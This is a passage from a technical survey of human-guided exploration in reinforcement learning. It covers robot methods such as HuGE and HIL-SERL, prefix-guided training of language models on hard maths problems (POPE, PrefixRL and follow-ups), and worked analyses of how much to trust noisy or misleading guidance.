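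The physical robots had other help. About once every 30 minutes, the bowl got stuck in a corner and a person nudged it. A camera tracked each robot and its surroundings, and the software that turned the images into coordinates took considerable tuning. Balsells and colleagues list this tuning and the demonstrations among GEAR's limitations.

### Later robot systems

Independent evidence is scarce. No other group appears to have published a replication of HuGE's or GEAR's experiments, and the team that built both methods also ran the direct comparison between them. CueLearner, from a different group, supports the broader idea, but its robot trained in simulation before it walked through a physical obstacle course.

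*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also asks people which of two intermediate goals is better. A high-level policy proposes these goals, and a low-level policy tries to reach them. Unlike in HuGE, the comparisons train a reward for the high-level policy, so people's mistakes can enter its training objective.

With MENTOR, as with GEAR, people may prefer intermediate goals right next to the final one long before the robot can reach them. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise goals that are too far from the robot's current position, and adjust the limit as the robot improves. They measure distance in steps, as DDL does, but unlike DDL they account for failures, by treating any goal the robot failed to reach as being at the maximum distance.

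Most recent work with physical robots relies on a more demanding kind of help, in which a person takes over the controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a prominent system of this kind, HIL-SERL. The operator first controls the robot remotely to record examples of success and failure, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. During training, the classifier's output is the reward, and the operator takes over when the robot does badly. The operator steps in less often as the robot improves.

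*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) trains mobile robots with arms. As in HuGE, human help guides exploration while something else defines success, but the help takes much more attention. People controlled 15–20% of the robot's steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. At the early rate, an hour of robot practice includes 9 to 12 minutes of human control, about as long as HuGE's annotator spent clicking in an entire training run. The operator also has to watch the rest of the hour to know when to step in.

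Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this need for constant attention limits how long and how widely such robots can train, and they replace the operator with automatic interventions. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a model detects when exploration has become unproductive and steers the robot back to a more promising state, and a person handles the rest. This reduced human interventions by 57% compared with the best existing methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

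The extra effort doesn't guarantee good guidance. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervised three simulated tasks. They tended to step in at a sensible time, when the robot stopped making progress. But their action was better than the robot's own in only 52–70% of the corrections, as judged by a reference estimate of each action's long-run value. *Q-OIL* therefore treats the corrections as hints that the robot doesn't have to copy.

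An operator's actions also enter the training data more directly than a click does. HIL-SERL stores these actions and learns from them along with the robot's own. According to *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), existing methods of this kind treat all the steps in a successful trajectory alike, so they can credit the wrong ones. For example, if the robot fumbles for ten seconds before a person takes over and finishes the task, these methods can credit the fumbling for the success.

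*CoachSI* (2026) describes a system closer to HuGE. A coach steers a simulated robot with a series of short instructions but never chooses its actions. The system keeps only the successful attempts and replaces the coach's instructions with the original task instruction, much as hindsight relabelling replaces the goal. It then uses these attempts and human demonstrations to fine-tune the part of the robot's model that predicts what the camera will see. The part that chooses actions stays fixed. After training, the robot works from the task instruction alone, without the coach.

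## Human-written partial solutions as exploration aids for language models

HuGE sends a robot back to a promising place and lets it explore from there. The opening lines of a human-written solution can similarly guide exploration by a language model that is learning to solve mathematics problems. The model continues from these lines on its own and learns from an automatic check of whether its final answer is correct.

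A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Like the target-only reward in the four rooms, it gives the model no direction until the first success.

### When all eight answers fail

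A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8.

The update then makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight are wrong, the average and every advantage are 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update and the computing time used to generate the answers is wasted.

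| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. This doesn't help when all eight answers in a group fail, because the standard deviation is also zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) points out that the signal is strongest when about half the answers are correct.

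If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer about 0.8% of the time, so the model needs 125 groups on average before it learns anything from that problem. Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems.

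The obvious remedies didn't work. Rewarding the model for keeping its next token unpredictable made its writing increasingly random without making more hard problems solvable. Rewarding it for getting at least one of several attempts right didn't help because that reward is also zero when every attempt fails.

Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, made things worse. In one test, the model trained on one hard problem and an unrelated easy one. It soon mastered the easy problem but learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of on-policy learning to keep improving where it already earns reward.

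### How POPE uses a known solution

Their own method is Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). "Privileged" refers to extra information that the model has only during training. They began with problems that the base model had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each, and collected a solution to each problem.

POPE then selects the shortest useful *guided prefix*, the opening part of the solution that the model will continue. It cuts each solution at evenly spaced points and tests whether the base model can finish from there. If the model always fails after reading 5 lines of a 40-line solution but succeeds once after reading 10, POPE uses the first 10. A 38-line prefix would make success easy, but the model would practise only the last two lines and learn little about how to begin. If no prefix leads to a correct answer, POPE uses a random one shorter than a quarter of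 the solution.

One problem is to find the smallest number that a certain sum, built from any n positive numbers, can never exceed. The guided prefix contains some notation and a suggestion to try the numbers 1, x, x² and so on, for a small x, but it ends before the sum is worked out. The model receives the problem, the prefix, and an instruction to study the partial solution, identify its steps, and continue from where it ends.

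The training set includes every hard problem twice, once with its prefix and once without. The model gets its early successes on the guided version. If two of eight guided answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25, so the model gets a training signal. It also practices the task it will face after training by attempting the unguided version.

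POPE includes the human-written prefix in the input and computes the loss only on the tokens the model writes, so it never trains the model to reproduce the human's text. This separates guidance from the training objective more strictly than HuGE does when it starts from demonstrations.

### Results on hard problems and contests

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts, always without a prefix. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for strong high-school students, and HMMT is generally harder.

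| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| GRPO on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| POPE on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |
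| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
| Imitating prefixes plus the model's own correct continuations | 5.1 / 24.5 | 38.1 / 77.6 | 30.1 / 50.9 |

The base model solved 7.4% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, although it had failed all 128 attempts when the researchers selected them. A problem that the model solves 0.57% of the time (its unrounded average) will go unsolved in 128 attempts about half the time. "Hard" here means rarely solved, so ordinary GRPO could still reach 13.6% by building on occasional successes.

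POPE improved on that by only two points with a single attempt, but by almost ten points with 16 attempts. The gap was much wider when the researchers added 1,000 easy problems to the training set. GRPO then scored 2.2% on the hard problems, and POPE scored 14.0%. This comparison is more relevant in practice because developers usually train on such mixtures.

The hard problems in the table are the training problems, so the model may have memorised some answers. The contests are a better test of general ability, but their results are more modest. With the easy problems included, POPE gained 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT in a single attempt. Each contest has only about 30 problems and the paper's table has no margins of error, so gains of a few points could be noise.

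A model trained to reproduce the full human solutions scored 2.0% on the hard problems, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. According to Qu and colleagues, human solutions are written in such a different style from the model's own reasoning that copying them disrupts it. Training the model to imitate the same prefix that POPE uses, followed by a correct continuation from the base model, raised the score on the hard problems to only 5.1%.

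This comes close to the direct comparison that HuGE's experiments lacked, because it uses the same guidance as a training target in one case and only to steer exploration in the other. The comparison is imperfect because the learning method also changes, from imitation to reinforcement learning.

### Why practice with a prefix helps without one

Qu and colleagues explain why practice from the middle of a solution can help a model that has to start from the beginning. With the prefix, the model learns how to finish from a good intermediate point. It then only has to find a way to reach such a point, instead of discovering a whole solution. Similarly, if someone carried the four-rooms robot to the last door, it could learn the final stretch and would then only need to find its own way to that door.

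For the robot, that could still be a long way. The researchers think language models have an advantage because, in long answers, they often recheck earlier steps, restate them or start over. A guided answer therefore passes through stages near the start of the problem, which the model could also reach without help.

To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the prefix. Compared with the usual instruction, training with this one raised success on the guided problems but lowered it on the unguided ones.

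The result fits the explanation, but there may be a simpler one. POPE excludes the human's text from the loss but not the model's paraphrase of it, so when an answer that restates the human's steps is correct, training makes those steps more probable in future answers. The new instruction prevents this.

The unguided answers also show signs of the human's influence. On the problem about the largest possible sum, the model trained with the usual instruction looked for extreme cases and considered making later numbers much smaller than earlier ones. The prefix had suggested this approach, though the model didn't use the prefix's sequence 1, x, x². The model trained with the altered instruction instead set all the numbers equal and tried standard inequalities. Because this comparison covers only one problem, it shows that such influence is possible but not how common it is.

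### PrefixRL

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, developed a similar method, PrefixRL, whose prefixes come from models instead of people. Amrith Setlur was a lead author of both papers, so they aren't independent. For each of 1,000 hard problems, the researchers sampled answers from the base model until one was correct. They cut that answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which added 3,000 prefixed problems to the 1,000 originals.

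In PrefixRL, the prefix forms the start of the model's answer. An ordinary update would therefore train the model on the prefix as well, pushing it toward text that it would almost never write. Setlur and colleagues *mask* the gradient on these tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss. If the prefix has h tokens, an answer with advantage A contributes

L = −A Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t > h,

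where x is the problem and yₜ is the token at position t. With a prefix of 6,000 tokens and a continuation of 3,000, the model reads all 9,000 but trains only on the last 3,000.

PrefixRL maximises the total success rate over all 4,000 problems, with and without prefixes. In general, adding problems to an objective can change which policy is best. Setlur and colleagues prove that it doesn't here if two assumptions hold:

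- Every solution that supplies a prefix is correct.
- The model is flexible enough that some setting of its parameters would produce exactly these solutions, each with probability 1.

Each problem contributes at most 1 to the total, so the total can't exceed 4,000. A policy that always writes the known solutions reaches this maximum, because it solves every original problem and, given a prefix, continues the same correct solution. Any policy that reaches 4,000 must score 1 on every original problem, so it is also optimal for the original objective.

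This guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, which preserves the whole ranking of policies, because the PrefixRL theorem covers only which policies rank first. Suppose one policy solves 2,900 of the prefixed problems and 300 of the originals, for a total of 3,200, and another solves 2,400 and 700, for a total of 3,100. The first scores higher on PrefixRL's objective, although it solves fewer than half as many of the original problems. Real training never reaches a perfect score, so only experiments can show whether practice with prefixes carries over to the original problems. The theorem also no longer applies if a solution is wrong.

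Partial solutions can also speed up learning. Suppose the model has to guess a hidden row of 40 bits and gets a reward only if all 40 are right, much like the bit-flipping problem. Without help, each attempt has about a one in a trillion chance of success. If the model is given the first 39 bits, it only has to guess the last one, so it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that bit, it can practise from 38 bits, and so on back to the start. Go-Explore trains its final policy backward along a successful trajectory for the same reason.

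### Gains over imitation followed by reinforcement learning

The strongest baseline in these experiments trained the model to imitate the same correct solutions, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. With a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained to write long reasoning, PrefixRL reached the same success rate as this baseline with half the compute, including the compute used to sample the solutions. Its final success rate on the original training problems was over three times the baseline's, a lead of more than 45 percentage points. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 30 points. PrefixRL raised the Llama model's single-attempt score from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

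Imitation seems to have hurt later exploration. After the model copied a small set of solutions, its answers became much less varied, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the few approaches that were left. PrefixRL kept more of the variety.

Setlur and colleagues also trained the model on prefixed problems alone. Its success rate without a prefix still rose, an effect they call *back-generalization*. This rise took longer when all the prefixes were very long, because the model was then trained only on the ends of solutions. Prefixes from Qwen worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own, but prefixes from Llama, the weaker source, helped Qwen less.

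### Abandoning a strategy in the prefix

A model that succeeds through back-generalization might just have learned the strategy in its prefixes. To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on prefixes from one solution to each of two hard problems and counted how often certain keywords appeared in its answers.

For one problem, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which gives the conditions for a list of numbers to be the connection counts of a network's members. Before training, the model mentioned the theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations. This share fell steadily during training, while mentions of a theorem by Dirichlet rose from below 2%. The same shift appeared when the model answered without a prefix, although it had not practised doing so. The reward had moved the model from the suggested approach to one that worked better.

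The evidence is limited because a keyword shows that an answer mentions a theorem, not that it relies on it. The prefixes also came from a correct solution, so the model gave up a less successful approach rather than detecting an error. Still, the experiment shows that guidance outside the loss doesn't have to determine the final strategy. The prefix makes an approach easy to try, but whether the model keeps using it depends on the reward.

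Another experiment in the paper separates learning an idea from learning its wording. The model trained on a problem about scheduling games in a sports league, with a full solution to a related problem about friendships among 300 people included in its input. After training, it solved the league problem within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem alone. It also solved the friendship problem 60% of the time, although it had never trained on answering that one. Yet it had become barely more likely to write the friendship solution word for word, so it had evidently learned something about this type of problem without memorising the text.

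### Tests by other researchers

POPE and PrefixRL both train a model partly on inputs it will never see in use. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Context GRPO* that masking the prefix doesn't fix this, because the probabilities in the loss still depend on the prefix. The guided half of the training improves the model's answers given the prefix, in the hope that its answers without the prefix will improve too. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a related concern, that a hint can produce correct answers without teaching the model anything that remains useful without the hint.

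As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues' method, OC-GRPO, weights each token by its probability without the prefix divided by its probability with it. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a prefix. If the weights apply to whole answers, correct guided answers get an average weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and wrong ones get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Successes that depended on the prefix then contribute little to training, and the model learns mostly from its failures.

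They tested this with their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL, using 595 hard problems and three sizes of an older model, Qwen2.5. The table shows average single-attempt success rates on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 billion | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

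The gains from prefixes were much smaller here than in the original papers, and with the smallest model PrefixRL did worse than plain GRPO. The results for the two smaller models come from one run each, so the small differences mean little. Qwen2.5 tends to write shorter answers with less rechecking, so weaker results would be expected if Qu and colleagues are right that rechecking carries the benefit over.

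The methods ranked differently on the hard training problems. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 6.1% of them in one attempt when trained with POPE and 4.5% with PrefixRL, compared with 1.3% with OC-GRPO and 1.0% with GRPO. Discounting prefix-dependent successes seems to have helped on the benchmarks but to have prevented most of the smaller model's progress on the problems the prefixes were meant to help it solve.

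Beliaev found a larger benefit by changing the prefix length during training. A prefix that initially gives a 50% success rate soon makes the problem too easy, and once all eight answers are correct, the advantages are zero again. His method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, therefore keeps adjusting the length to hold the average success rate near 50%. If prefixes covering 40% of the solution give a success rate of 30%, and prefixes covering 45% give 40%, the method extends the line through these two points and next tries prefixes covering 50%. Harder problems get slightly longer prefixes than easier ones. In the last fifth of training, the prefixes shrink to nothing.

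With Qwen3-1.7B and equal compute budgets, this method solved 48.2% of held-out problems without a prefix, compared with 36.2% for a version of PrefixRL and 30.1% for GRPO. After training, the model could solve about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts, using a single unaided attempt at each. The budgets did not include the compute used to measure each problem's difficulty beforehand.

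Other methods give help more selectively. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the model part of a solution only after all its own attempts have failed, and keeps a guided answer for training only if it scores higher than every unguided one. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives hints only at the critical steps of a solution and gradually withdraws them.

### The cost of a worked solution

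These methods share HuGE's basic idea but need a very different kind of guidance. A HuGE volunteer spends only a few seconds per click, whereas a POPE solution has to come from someone who can solve a problem that the model failed 128 times. Writing the solution can take an expert hours, and it helps with only that problem.

In return, people have to supply the solution only once. POPE can reuse the same prefix throughout training, whereas HuGE needs fresh comparisons. The prefix also gives more help, because it puts the model directly into a state that it might never have reached, while HuGE's robot has to get to its breadcrumb state by itself.

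Qu and colleagues note that human solutions already exist for most mathematics training problems. Having people write the long, exploratory reasoning that models produce would be prohibitively expensive, and POPE avoids this by using ordinary solutions as starting points. In a field without published solutions, someone would have to write them.

Humans wrote only some of the solutions used in these experiments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the solutions in POPE, and models wrote all of those in PrefixRL and Beliaev's work. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. One solution that Qu and colleagues print as human-written contains no proof of its two claims, that a suitable set of numbers exists and that no smaller set would work.

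## How far to trust the guidance

A robot that follows people's scores closely learns quickly when the scores are right and slowly when they are wrong. In HuGE, the inverse temperature α sets how closely the robot follows them. At zero it explores uniformly, and at large values it nearly always picks the best-scored places. Torne and colleagues give no value for α in their list of settings and no schedule for changing it, but their selection rule is simple enough to calculate the effect of different values.

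### The worst slowdown

Suppose the robot has visited N places, and the best and worst scores differ by Δ. The robot picks a place with score f with probability e^(−αf) divided by the sum of the same expression over all N places. The least likely choice is the place with the highest score, f_max. No term in the sum can be larger than e^(−αf_min), so the whole sum is at most N times that. Every place therefore has a probability of at least

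e^(−αf_max) / (N e^(−αf_min)) = e^(−αΔ) / N.

Uniform exploration would give each of the N places a probability of 1/N. Compared with that, the scores can make a useful place at most e^(αΔ) times less likely if they are misleading, or at most e^(αΔ) times more likely if they are good. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so the gain can't exceed a factor of N, while the possible loss keeps growing with αΔ.

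For example, if 10 of 1,000 visited places are useful and people score those 10 places 3 points better than the rest, the chance of picking a useful place is 10e^(3α) / (10e^(3α) + 990). If people instead score the useful places 3 points worse, the exponents change sign.

| Rule | Chance of a useful place, scores right | Average choices needed | Chance of a useful place, scores reversed | Average choices needed |
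|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| α = 1 | 17% | 6 | 0.05% | about 2,000 |
| α = 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.0025% | about 40,000 |
| α = 3 | 99% | 1.0 | 0.00012% | about 800,000 |

Compared with uniform exploration, reversed scores make a useful choice about 20 times rarer at α = 1 and 400 times rarer at α = 2. Raising α from 2 to 3 saves about a fifth of the choices if the scores are right, but makes the worst-case delay 20 times longer.

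The range Δ also changes during training. In the Bradley–Terry fit, the gap between two places' scores is about 2 when 88 people in 100 agree and 4.6 when 99 do. If everyone agrees, the gap keeps growing throughout training. So even with α unchanged, the robot becomes more cautious when people disagree and more confident when they are unanimous, even if they have all made the same mistake.

*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same exponential rule to split a puzzle-solving program's effort among the states it has visited. It first divides each state's estimated distance to the goal by the estimate at the start. Doubling every estimate therefore leaves the split unchanged, so α keeps the same meaning from one puzzle to the next. HuGE's scores have no meaningful zero, so a similar correction would have to divide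 by their range instead.

### Reserving some choices for uniform exploration

A simple safeguard is to ignore the scores in a fixed share ε of the choices and pick uniformly. A place that the goal selector would choose with probability p then has a probability of

ε/N + (1 − ε)p.

The first term doesn't depend on the scores, so even with bad scores the robot needs at most 1/ε times as many choices as it would with uniform exploration. If the scores are good, it needs at most 1/(1 − ε) times as many as it would without the safeguard. With ε at 10%, the robot could need up to 10 times as many choices as uniform exploration if the scores are bad, and the safeguard adds at most about 11% if they are good.

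In the example with α = 2, this safeguard lowers the chance of a useful choice from 80% to 72% when the scores are right. When they are reversed, the robot needs about 980 choices instead of 40,000. The limit on the slowdown doesn't depend on α or Δ, so a robot with this safeguard can use a large α. CueLearner's alternate episodes and POPE's one-to-one mix of guided and unguided problems are more cautious. Both leave half the practice unguided, which would limit the slowdown to a factor of two if the guided half did no harm.

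Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* for programs that search through sequences of actions. If a program mixes several guides in equal shares, the guaranteed limit on its search time is at most the number of guides times the limit for the best one. By the same logic, a robot that divided its choices equally between people's scores, Go-Explore's novelty counts and uniform exploration would need at most about three times as many choices as it would using only the best of the three.

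This works less well if the program mixes the guides at every action. Giving 10% of each decision to uniform choice can reduce the probability of a route the guide favors by a factor of up to 1/0.9 per step, or about 38,000 over 100 steps. HuGE picks one breadcrumb state per episode, so this reduction doesn't build up along the route. For programs that do mix at every action, Orseau and colleagues suggest a mixing rate that falls with depth. One version limits the total reduction to a factor of 101 over the same 100 steps, but makes it harder to depart from the guide late in the sequence.

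Even so, a little randomness at every step can help. In one test, a trained neural network guided the search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Adding 1% of uniform random choice cut the total number of positions searched from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. The easier levels took more searching and the hardest took less. The network was a good guide on nearly all the levels, but without the randomness, its failures on two of them took 3.9 million positions, compared with about 2.7 million for the other 998 combined.

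### Several stages in a row

The real slowdown can exceed the limits above. The calculation for HuGE counts choices, but the robot also has to walk to the place it chose. If misleading scores have kept it away from a door, its policy has been trained on few examples of how to get there and may fail to reach it. The calculation also compares choices from the same 1,000 places, but in practice bad guidance fills the list with places near dead ends. If the list grows to 2,000 and still contains only 10 useful places, even a uniform choice is half as likely to pick a useful one.

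Most tasks also have several stages. HuGE keeps every place it has visited, so the times for the stages add rather than multiply. If uniform exploration takes 100 choices to find each of three doors, it needs 300 in total. If the scores cut two of the stages to 6 choices each but raise the third to 2,000, the robot needs 2,012. One badly misjudged stage can cancel the benefit of good guidance in the others.

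*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) develops the theory for a program that can resume its search from any visited state and divides its effort among these states by weight. Dividing the number of steps each stage would need alone by the share of the weight on its starting state gives one number per stage, and the largest of these limits the total. If two stages need 1,000 steps each and their starting states have 50% and 1% of the weight, the numbers are 2,000 and 100,000, so the search is guaranteed to take at most about 100,000 steps.

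They also give an example in which guidance that is nearly always wrong is still valuable. A program has to find the one solution among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes of 100 yes-or-no decisions. The guidance marks 1,000 of the states the program can reach after 50 decisions, but only one of them leads to the solution. Finding all the marked states and searching beyond each one takes about 560 billion times fewer steps than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, because it replaces one long search with many much shorter ones.

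Misleading marks still add search steps that no algorithm can avoid. If there are *q* marked states, and the solution is equally likely to be anywhere within *a* steps beyond one of them, every algorithm needs at least (*q* + 1)2^(*a*−1) steps on average, even if it is given the locations of all the marks in advance. Doubling the number of marks roughly doubles this minimum, and increasing *a* by one doubles it. These results apply to puzzles in which a program can return to any state exactly, which is harder to do with a robot in a building.

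### HuGE with noisy and missing answers

Torne and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers in the four rooms by adding random noise to the distances that the simulated annotator compares. With more noise, the robot took longer to learn to reach the target, but its final policy was just as accurate.

In one run, the noise was 1, in a building where the start is about 1.6 from the target. If this means a standard deviation of 1 on each distance, the annotator would get 36% of comparisons wrong for places 0.5 apart, roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms, and would prefer the start to the target 13% of the time. The goal selector ended up with three peaks, only one of them at the target. The robot explored around all three and learned to reach each one, so it could still do the task.

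This was a fairly mild test, because the noise differed from one answer to the next. Most answers still favored the closer place, and the disagreement among them kept the scores close together, so the robot spread its choices more evenly. The test doesn't cover mistakes that people share, such as all overlooking the same wall.

In a second test, the researchers stopped updating the goal selector when the robot entered one of the earlier rooms. From then on, the robot relied on scores for places that nobody had compared. It still learned to reach the target, but took longer the earlier the updates stopped. Torne and colleagues attribute the recovery to three features of HuGE:

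- The robot takes random actions after each walk, which can carry it into a new room.
- Relabelling trains the policy on every place the robot reaches, whatever its score.
- The selection rule leaves a small chance of picking the final goal.

In a third test, the annotator answered only if the two places differed by at least a set distance. With a threshold of 0.5, the answers revealed little more than which room was closer. The robot still made progress, but much more slowly.

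All three tests used the four rooms, where novelty search nearly succeeds without human answers, so a robot with poor guidance could fall back on it. If undirected exploration rarely succeeds in harder tasks such as block stacking, poor guidance there could delay learning for longer than any practical training run.

### Reducing trust over time

Guidance is most useful early, when the agent has little experience of its own. Many methods therefore weight guidance heavily at first and then reduce the weight, as Knox and Stone's methods and PIES do after each episode.

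*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) instead reduces the weight after every action. Its agent uses action biasing, and the weight on predicted approval starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step. It halves in about 6,900 steps and reaches 1% after about 46,000.

Counting steps makes the schedule depend on how well the agent is doing. Episodes end at the goal or after 1,000 steps. After 30 episodes that all run to the limit, w is down to 0.05, while after 30 successful episodes of 20 steps each, it is still 0.94. So an agent that keeps failing abandons the guidance after fewer episodes. This helps if bad advice caused the failures, but not if the task is simply hard.

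In tests on a small maze and a taxi game, a simulated trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. An agent that relied on feedback alone stopped improving, but DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward and did best. Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a physical maze using a person's facial expressions, captured by a camera, as feedback. The software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, but the car still learned. They report no run without the person, so it is unclear how much the feedback helped.

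A small weight can still be too large if the task reward is small. In the simulated maze, each step costs 0.01, so a step in the wrong direction and back costs 0.02. The predicted approval for a good and a bad action can differ by 2. If the trainer is consistently wrong about an action, the task reward can't outweigh that until w falls below about 0.01, after some 46,000 steps. (This ignores discounting.)

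Until then, the agent can go against the trainer's advice only through random actions, which settle at 10% of all steps. There are four directions, so the chance of any particular disapproved move is 2.5%, and the chance of three particular disapproved moves in a row is 1 in 64,000. The simulated trainer ignored walls and approved every move that reduced the distance to the goal in rows and columns, so a detour around a wall could require several disapproved moves.

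A fixed schedule also requires someone to guess how good the guidance will be, and small differences in quality can matter a lot. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), an agent given advice that was correct 95% of the time learned about as well as one given perfect advice. At 80%, it did about as well as an agent with no advice. One likely reason is that errors accumulate when advice concerns single actions. At 95% accuracy, ten pieces of advice in a row are all correct 60% of the time, but at 80% this falls to 11%. When advice was imperfect, the agent did better with lower "learner obedience", meaning that it ignored some of the advice.

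Another approach is to estimate the guide's reliability from experience. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards and sees the results of an expert's choices, but not which actions the expert took. If the learner assumes that the expert always acts optimally, occasional mistakes only slow it down. With an adversarial expert, there is a threshold beyond which the learner becomes "confidently wrong" and never recovers. Here the expert's results directly change the learner's beliefs, whereas HuGE's scores change only where the robot goes.

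Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the learner keep a separate estimate of how often the expert takes each action. At every step, it learns from either the expert or its own experience, whichever is expected to reveal more about the best action. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so they approximate it. They also assume that the expert can't invent results.

HuGE could use the choices it reserves for uniform exploration as a cruder check on the scores. If episodes that start from highly rated places reach useful new states no more often than episodes that start from random places, the scores aren't helping and the robot could lower α. But it's hard to decide which new states are useful without asking the same people again.

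### Guarantees for unreliable advice

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) describes two guarantees that researchers usually want from algorithms that use unreliable advice. *Consistency* means that when the advice is good, the algorithm does almost as well as possible, and *robustness* means that when the advice is bad, it does almost as well as an algorithm that gets no advice.

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, prove both kinds of guarantee for reinforcement learning with a limited number of states and actions. The advice is a set of predicted values for the actions. They measure *regret*, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with always acting optimally. In the simplest case, with one state, A actions and T attempts, regret without advice is roughly √(AT). Their algorithm has a setting λ between 0 and 1. Ignoring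 constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

- √(λAT) if the advice doesn't underrate the best action or overrate any other action above it, and
- √(AT/λ) whatever the advice is.

With 100 actions and 10,000 attempts, regret without advice is about 1,000. Setting λ to 0.04 reduces regret by a factor of five, to 200, if the advice is good, but regret can rise by the same factor, to 5,000, if the advice is bad. A smaller λ increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

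The algorithm explores without following the advice for the first λT attempts, 400 in this case. It then follows the advice, but corrects any prediction that conflicts with what it has observed. If the advice gives an action a value of 0.2 but the observed results put it between 0.5 and 0.7, the algorithm uses 0.5. DQN-TAMER uses the reverse schedule, relying on the guidance most at the start. The algorithm explores first because the advice might underrate the best action so badly that an agent following it would never try that action and discover the mistake. HuGE reduces this danger by never letting a visited place's probability fall to zero.

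In repeated games against an opponent that learns, a player generally can't guarantee both a near-best result when advice is roughly accurate and vanishing average regret when it is inaccurate, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Black-Box Advice* that an algorithm can get better guarantees from predicted action values than from advice of unknown origin, because the values help it switch between the advice and a safe alternative.

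It also helps to allow for bias as well as random noise. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses agents that learn from comparisons made by M people over K episodes, where the labels deviate from the true preferences by a limited total amount ω. An algorithm that allows for this deviation has regret of about √(K/M) + ω, while one that treats every error as random noise can have regret of about ω√K. With 10,000 episodes, one person and ω = 10, these come to about 110 and 1,000. Asking 25 people instead of one lowers the first figure to about 30, because adding people reduces the √(K/M) term but not ω.

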